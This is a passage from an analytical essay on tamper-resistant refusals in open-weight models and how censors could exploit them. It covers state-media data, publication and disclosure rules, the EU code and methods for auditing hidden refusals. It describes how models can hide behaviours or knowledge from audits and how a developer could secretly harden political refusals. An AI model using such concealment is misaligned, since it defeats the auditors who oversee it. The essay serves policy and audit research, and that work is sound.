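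A censor could filter more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can remove a subject if the developer sets it to delete anything remotely suspicious, though the model then does worse at everything else. Removing 4 June this way could also remove much of modern Chinese history and many travel guides to Beijing. Their finer method would suit a censor better, since it could remove two sentences from a long history of China and keep the rest. It also made their models easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, a model trained without medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. Nobody in these studies tried the method on a political subject, but there is no obvious reason it would work only on medical ones.

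The released Chinese models suggest that erasing such subjects is hard, or at least that companies haven't done it. The Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested still contained many of the censored facts, although Chinese law gives Alibaba a strong reason to prefer a model without them. The historical errors that Frank got from Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret, since the model may have contained little information about the events, or his intervention may have damaged the information it had.

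How much this proves depends on whether the companies tried to remove the facts. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. If Alibaba did this and the facts survived, then filtering out a famous event is difficult. If it filtered only lightly because refusals were enough to satisfy the regulator, their survival shows very little. A company that wants to sell its model abroad also has a reason to train on foreign text, which includes uncensored accounts of 4 June.

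Fame matters more here than politics does. How widely people have documented something is also separate from how much text it takes to explain it, as these examples show:

| | A few sentences restore it | Restoring it takes a lot of technical text |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely documented** | The Tiananmen killings: hard to erase, easy to restore | School chemistry: hard to erase, and slow to restore if a developer managed it |
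| **Rarely documented** | A protest in a small town: easy to erase, easy to restore for anyone who knows about it | Making a nerve agent: easier to erase, costly to restore |

The argument from rarity is based on comparing the Tiananmen killings with the nerve agent, where the contrast is greatest. Most of what a censor deletes is more like the small-town protest, which might survive in only a dozen posts and one local news report. A filter could remove knowledge of that protest as thoroughly as it removes weapons expertise, perhaps by accident, and only a witness or a reader of those posts could put it back.

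### State media in the training data

A government can also influence what models learn by adding text. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus", a collection of training text that the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily developed for Chinese models. They add that state control of public text affects foreign models too, since foreign developers collect the same web pages.

For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.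 Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the text.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights on more of it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after training on 64,000 articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country. Training on other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less.

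Commercial models show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters who didn't know which was which judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent. Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere, and found that the less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its rulers. This is a correlation, and national differences in what people write could explain some of it.

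The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-3.5. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Messing, who worked on the original study, found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates than the models first tested.

This works surprisingly well, given that O'Brien and colleagues failed at something similar. They added false biology documents to the training data to try to make their filtered models even harder to retrain, but got no convincing benefit. They suspect this was because the documents didn't form a coherent set of beliefs. State media does have that consistency, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they repeat key ideas in the same words. It is also easier to get a model to give a slanted answer than to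 give it a false belief about virology.

State media makes the alternatives worse for people who read only Chinese, without anyone having to tamper with a model or pass a law. It doesn't erase knowledge of 4 June from foreign models.

### Readers who don't know what is missing

A few sentences are enough to restore a censored event to a model, but only if someone has them to supply. A would-be poisoner knows that he lacks a recipe, whereas a student who grew up with censored textbooks may not know that anything happened in June 1989. She would then have no reason to question the omission, let alone correct it. A student who already knew the facts could correct the model, but she wouldn't need it to learn them.

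A refusal at least gives the user a hint that something is being withheld. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a 2026 study of Chinese models that handle images and text, found that open refusals were rare. Across 21,708 trials, the models refused 3 per cent of Chinese prompts and 5 per cent of English ones. They followed the state's framing in 16 per cent of replies to Chinese prompts and 6 per cent of replies to English ones. The people most exposed to censorship would therefore get more slanted answers and slightly fewer refusals.

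Letting the model search the web would help in an open country, where it would soon find an accurate account, but it helps less where the accessible web carries mostly official material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, reports that these outlets account for as much as 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur. It also finds that searching state media can widen the differences between a model's answers in different languages. A Uyghur reader who asks about Xinjiang could get the official account from both the model's training and its search results.

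A historian in Berlin could easily add the missing facts about a famous event to a model and publish it, but a student in Ürümqi would still have to find that model and get past the state's blocks, which is often hard. Filtering therefore favours safety over censorship most clearly in countries where censoring one model has the least effect.

### Refusals that depend on what the user intends

Filtering can only protect against misuse that requires unusual knowledge. Writing a letter that tricks a pensioner into transferring her savings takes the same skill as writing a genuine letter from her bank, and a harassment campaign takes little more than ordinary language and persistence. Removing everything that helps with fraud would leave a model that couldn't write letters. These requests are harmful because of the user's intention, so the developer has to rely on refusals, which current methods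 barely protect.

Experiments on toxic language support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic or harmful text out of the training data, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of those projects, they found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without specialized knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

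Finding flaws in software falls somewhere in between. It takes expertise, but programmers need almost all of the same knowledge to write secure code, so filtering it out would make the model much worse at programming, one of its most common uses.

Censors face the same limit. Planning a protest march takes the same skills as planning a marathon, and criticising a minister takes the same skills as criticising a restaurant. No filter on the training data could stop a model from helping to organise protests without making it useless for organising anything. A government that wants the model to refuse therefore has to train it to do so, and someone may later remove that refusal.

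## Limits on what gets protected: publication, disclosure and outside checks

Neither tamper-resistant training nor data filtering limits which refusals a developer can try to make durable, so any limit has to come from researchers, companies or governments. Ball and Hackemann propose remedies for alignment methods in general: more transparency, benchmarks that work without the developer's help, competition between many models, and greater awareness among users and researchers. They don't propose restricting publication or having rival states agree on a list, and they don't apply their remedies to tamper resistance, so the arguments on those points are inferences from how the training works.

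### Publishing models without the code

Researchers could publish a finished model whose refusals on weapons are hard to remove, or a dataset limited to weapons, and keep the general-purpose training code private. A censor could use the model but couldn't easily make it refuse the topics it wants to censor in the same tamper-resistant way. This would mainly hold back governments with few AI researchers. Nearly everyone who works on the method would also have to cooperate, since any censor could use a single public implementation.

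It is too late to restrict access to existing methods. TAR's code is public, and *TamperBench* comes with a free toolkit that reimplements seven defences, including TAR, so that users can harden models themselves. Even without code, a capable team could rebuild TAR from the paper, which describes the objective, the simulated attacks and the main settings.

Researchers could still hold back future improvements. TAR worked much better once Tamirisa and colleagues maximised entropy instead of trying to keep the attacker's loss high. A team that saw only the finished model might have taken anywhere from a week to months to discover this.

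Biologists have tried withholding details of this kind. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. But scientists who monitor flu outbreaks wanted those details, and nobody had a working system for sharing them only with approved people. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its position and supported full publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

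The board's recommendation therefore delayed full publication by about half a year. The dispute also led flu researchers to pause such experiments for a year, and led the American government to introduce a policy for reviewing dangerous biological research before funding it.

Publication limits would probably achieve less for tamper resistance than for the flu work. The flu work came from two laboratories with special containment facilities, and two journals controlled its publication. Anyone with enough computing power can work on tamper resistance, and researchers in the field usually post their papers online without waiting for a journal.

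Secrecy would also make it harder to check whether a defence works. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied TAR to a newer Llama model and found how quickly it can fail. With access only to a finished model, they could have attacked it but not tested TAR's training method on another.

Publishing a weapons dataset without a training method helps only developers who already have one, and the data may itself be dangerous. A determined censor can ignore all these restrictions by using the code that is already public or paying engineers to improve it.

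### Disclosing the protected list

Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. For tamper resistance, this would mean disclosing what the safeguards cover. A company choosing a model could then avoid one with tamper-resistant political refusals, and journalists could ask the developer to justify them.

A public list of subjects with the number of prompts on each would be enough, while auditors read the full file in confidence, because some of the prompts could help a poisoner. RepNoise protected against categories of harm that its training data left out, so even an honest list could omit some of what a safeguard covers. The developer should therefore also test which other refusals have become harder to remove.

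A dishonest developer could leave the political prompts off the list. If the developer published a digital fingerprint of the file before release, an auditor could later confirm that the file hadn't changed, but not that the developer had trained on that file alone. A censor could also disclose the prompts under a vague heading such as "public security". Disclosure therefore works only if the developer is honest or a government can check. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that it fails when the developer is beyond the law's reach or the state is the censor.

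### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for tamper resistance. Its safety chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model's safeguards therefore have to withstand fine-tuning, though the code doesn't specify how much. The code also lists other kinds of safeguard, including filtering training data and withholding the weights at first, so a developer could comply without using anything like TAR.

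The robustness requirement applies to safeguards against "systemic risks", which the code defines elsewhere. Every signatory must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for further risks, using a list of examples that includes both "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content" and threats to freedom of expression.

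A developer could cite "false content" to justify hardening a refusal to discuss a disputed election, and a critic could cite freedom of expression against it. Under the code, though, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the European market. An accurate account of 4 June 1989 would hardly qualify. But the code's robustness requirement is a minimum, so it doesn't stop developers from hardening other refusals.

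Because the requirement and the list of risks are separate, another government could copy the requirement and attach its own list. If it used the 31 risks in China's national standard, the same requirement would make companies harden political refusals as well as refusals about biological weapons. This is plausible because CSET thinks the European code may shape expectations of AI developers around the world. A robustness rule should therefore name the content it covers in the same provision, so that nobody can adopt the requirement without the list.

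The code also requires a signatory to write a report before releasing a model, listing the topics the model is meant to refuse and describing its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules, the report goes to the EU's AI Office with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary. A developer could therefore cite its own government's secrecy laws to withhold political topics. The list of refused topics also needn't show which refusals the developer has hardened.

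The safety chapter covers only a few companies. Its chairs wrote it on the assumption that 5 to 15 developers would fall under the rules for systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama-3-8B, the model on which Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR, had about 15 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, which gives

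6 · (8 × 10⁹) · (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³,

or about 7 per cent of the threshold. Models that people can easily run and alter at home will mostly fall below it.

### Audits without the developer's help

Ball and Hackemann want benchmarks that anyone can run to measure censorship and political bias around the world. Most existing ones cover a single country or a narrow type of question. Such benchmarks don't require the developer's cooperation, but they do require money and people who know what a particular government wants to hide.

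Auditors can audit open-weight models better than closed ones. *Seamless Deception* (2026) finds that a model can conceal knowledge in audits that rely on a company's online service. It recommends that auditors get the weights, which developers of open-weight models have already published.

A fixed benchmark can find only the refusals its makers thought to test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a crawler that starts without a list of subjects. It gets a model to name sensitive subjects, uses each one to find more, and tests each new subject with six requests. If the model refuses at least half of them, the crawler counts the subject as forbidden.

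The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose developers had published its refusal training data. It found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts (the paper's results table shows 30). Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28, which suggests that the crawler adds little when a model answers questions about its own rules. The crawler's advantage was clearer with a DeepSeek model, where it found the politically sensitive topics that direct questions missed.

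The crawler also found political refusals in a smaller version of Perplexity's R1 1776, which Perplexity had declared free of censorship after running a fixed benchmark. The refusals appeared when Rager and colleagues ran a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to save memory. The crawler found no censorship in the full-precision copy. People with ordinary computers often use quantised models, so auditors need to test those copies as well as the developer's original.

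Missing reasoning can be another clue. The DeepSeek model skipped its written reasoning in 96 per cent of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined, but only about 60 per cent of the answers without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless replies and longer answers that followed the Chinese government's position.

Auditors can also look for unusual behaviour in the activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those where the two models' activations differ most. If the ordinary prompts don't involve the hidden behaviour, the trusted model won't learn it, so prompts related to it should produce a large difference.

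They tested this on 518 groups of prompts and scored how close to the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 as a perfect score. For political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the score was 0.54 with one measure of difference and 0.30 with another, compared with about 0.16 for a random order. Such a ranking would help an auditor decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove censorship. The researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the behaviours they were looking for. An auditor whose prompts came nowhere near the hidden subject would probably miss it.

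Tamper resistance could interfere with some audits. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden behaviours in controlled tests, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. If this method requires fine-tuning the suspect model, a defence that blocks or disrupts fine-tuning might also block the audit. Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem by fine-tuning only the trusted model, and the crawler avoids it because it doesn't change any weights. None of these studies tested an audit on a tamper-resistant model, so the size of the problem is unknown.

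How a developer trains a behaviour into a model also affects how easily auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent found behaviours trained with synthetic documents more easily than those trained with demonstrations, and further training to keep the models from confessing made the audits harder. Developers usually teach refusals with demonstrations, which may make them harder to find. But a refusal has to appear whenever someone asks about the forbidden subject, so it is harder to hide than a behaviour that a secret phrase triggers.

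A censor's best response is probably to replace refusals with the official account, because the crawler counts refusals and Yadav and colleagues exclude historical revisionism from their benchmark. Noels and colleagues can detect missing facts, but their method depends on other models' answers. With a panel of 14 models and a threshold of 80 per cent, a fact must appear in at least 12 answers before its absence from another counts as an omission. If three of the 14 models leave the fact out, the method records no omission. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking answers against historical sources as well as other models.

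None of these audits shows whether a refusal is hard to remove. To test this, an auditor could add political questions to the *TamperBench* toolkit, try to remove both the safety and the political refusals, and compare the results with those from an unprotected model of similar size.

### A list agreed among rival states

Rival governments could apply the agreement test by agreeing on a short list of refusals to protect. The list would probably exclude most political refusals, but agreeing on it would require the cooperation of the governments most likely to censor.

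The list could be a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would require every developer to harden the refusals on the list and leave each free to add more. Governments could accept that fairly easily, but it would do nothing to prevent censorship. A maximum would forbid developers to harden anything else. It would rule out a hardened refusal to discuss 4 June, so the Chinese government would have good reason to reject it.

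A minimum could even help censors. If a treaty required developers everywhere to make refusals of weapons requests harder to remove, every country with AI developers would need engineers who knew how to do it. Once the method was running, those engineers could extend it to political prompts with only more data.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rival governments can agree on a list of specific chemicals and on factory inspections. But it exempts law enforcement, including riot control, so police can use tear gas even though the convention bans it as a method of warfare. Governments negotiating a protected list might likewise agree to include "extremism" while having quite different people in mind.

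A censor could agree to a maximum list of hardened refusals and secretly break the agreement, so enforcing it would depend on the same audits as before. But the list would give auditors a clear standard. They would only have to show that a developer had hardened a refusal outside it, without first deciding whether the refusal was political.

### Many models with different rules

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be neutral. They want a variety of models, which they compare to a choice of newspapers. Noels and colleagues also call for models from a wider range of countries and ideologies.

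But variety can lower *A*, the difficulty of getting an equally good model without the rule, for the poisoner as well as the historian. To confine durable protection to safety, every capable open model therefore has to protect the same weapons refusals, and at least some have to leave political questions alone. An agreed minimum could help with the first condition, and competition could help with the second.

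Competition doesn't guarantee different rules, though. Ball and Hackemann note that a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules to all its users than to train a separate model for each market. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu compete but answer to the same regulator. The number of models on Hugging Face also overstates the variety, since many are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. If the developer of a popular base model hardened its political refusals, many of the models derived from it would probably keep them. A censor can also block foreign models, leaving most people in the country with only the models he allows.

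Users also have to know that they might need another model. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even short lessons in media literacy can help people recognise misinformation and suggest similar teaching about censorship in language models. The evidence comes from other media, so it may not carry over to a fluent chatbot that gives the official account. A censor who controls the schools could also omit those lessons.

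Ball and Hackemann also want researchers to think harder about misuse. Many AI conferences now ask for a statement on a paper's effects on society, but ICML, which gave Ball and Hackemann their award, allows a stock sentence in many cases. Researchers developing a new tamper-resistance method would learn far more about the risk of censorship by testing whether hardening refusals about weapons also hardens refusals about politics than by writing a general statement.

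### Fifty hidden political prompts

Suppose a developer hardens a model's refusals with 1,000 weapons prompts and 50 political ones, publishes the weights, and discloses only the weapons prompts. The political prompts cover five subjects, with ten prompts on each, and the model openly refuses them all. Publication limits don't help, because the developer already has the method. The other checks would work as follows:

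| Check | Help needed from the developer | Finds the 50? | Shows that they are hardened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the disclosed list | An honest list | No | No |
| Reading the training file | The real file | Yes | Yes, if the file is labelled |
| Running a fixed benchmark | None | If it covers the subjects | No |
| Running a crawler | None | Probably | No |
| Comparing activations with a trusted model | None | Possibly | No |
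| Running the same attacks on both kinds of refusal | None | Only after another check has found them | Yes |

An inspector could read all 1,050 prompts in a day, but only if the developer handed over the real file. The European code gives independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards against the systemic risk in question. This access could also help them find hidden refusals, but the developer could remove the weapons refusals from that version and leave the political ones in. Comparing it with the fully safeguarded version would then show only the weapons refusals.

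A benchmark's chances depend on how many subjects it covers. Suppose there are 1,000 politically sensitive subjects in the world and the benchmark covers 100 of them at random. It would include at least one of the developer's five with a probability of about

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

With 400 subjects, the figure would be about 92 per cent. The subjects in real benchmarks aren't chosen at random. Any competent benchmark would include Tiananmen, but it might well miss all five subjects if they were protests in small towns.

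The crawler, which doesn't need a list of subjects, found about five in six of Tulu's forbidden topics, and at that rate it would be very unlikely to miss all five. But Tulu's topics were broad categories such as privacy and misinformation, and a model might never name a small-town protest when asked about sensitive subjects. Comparing activations could also point to the political prompts, but the weapons prompts would probably stand out too, so the auditor would have to read the highest-scoring prompts and notice that some had nothing to do with weapons.

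After finding some of the 50, the auditor could attack them and the weapons refusals with the same settings. If both lasted much longer than the refusals in a similar unprotected model, the developer would have to explain why the 50 were so durable. It might say that the protection had spread from the weapons prompts by accident. The auditor could test this by hardening a comparable model on only the disclosed prompts and checking whether its political refusals became as durable.

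None of this removes the refusals from copies people have already downloaded, so a recall wouldn't work here, although the European Commission lists it among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. Hugging Face could put a warning on the model's page, and a regulator could order the developer to publish a corrected version, but users would then have to learn about the problem and replace their copies.

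Outsiders could also publish a repaired copy. This would usually take few resources with present defences, since at least one attack succeeded against every model in *TamperBench*. The auditor's main difficulty today would be finding the 50 prompts.

With much stronger defences, undoing the censorship could itself be dangerous. The same training protects both sets of refusals, so a method for removing the 50 may also remove the 1,000. An auditor who published the method to help historians would also give it to poisoners. A censor could exploit this by mixing political prompts with weapons prompts, so that anyone undoing the censorship would risk weakening the weapons protection.

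A safer repair would start from the weights as they were before the hardening. The law could require developers to deposit those weights with a trusted institution, which would harden them again on the weapons prompts alone if an audit found political ones. The institution would have to guard its copy carefully, because a poisoner would want it. If the government that ordered the 50 prompts also controlled the institution, its staff would be unlikely to make the repair.
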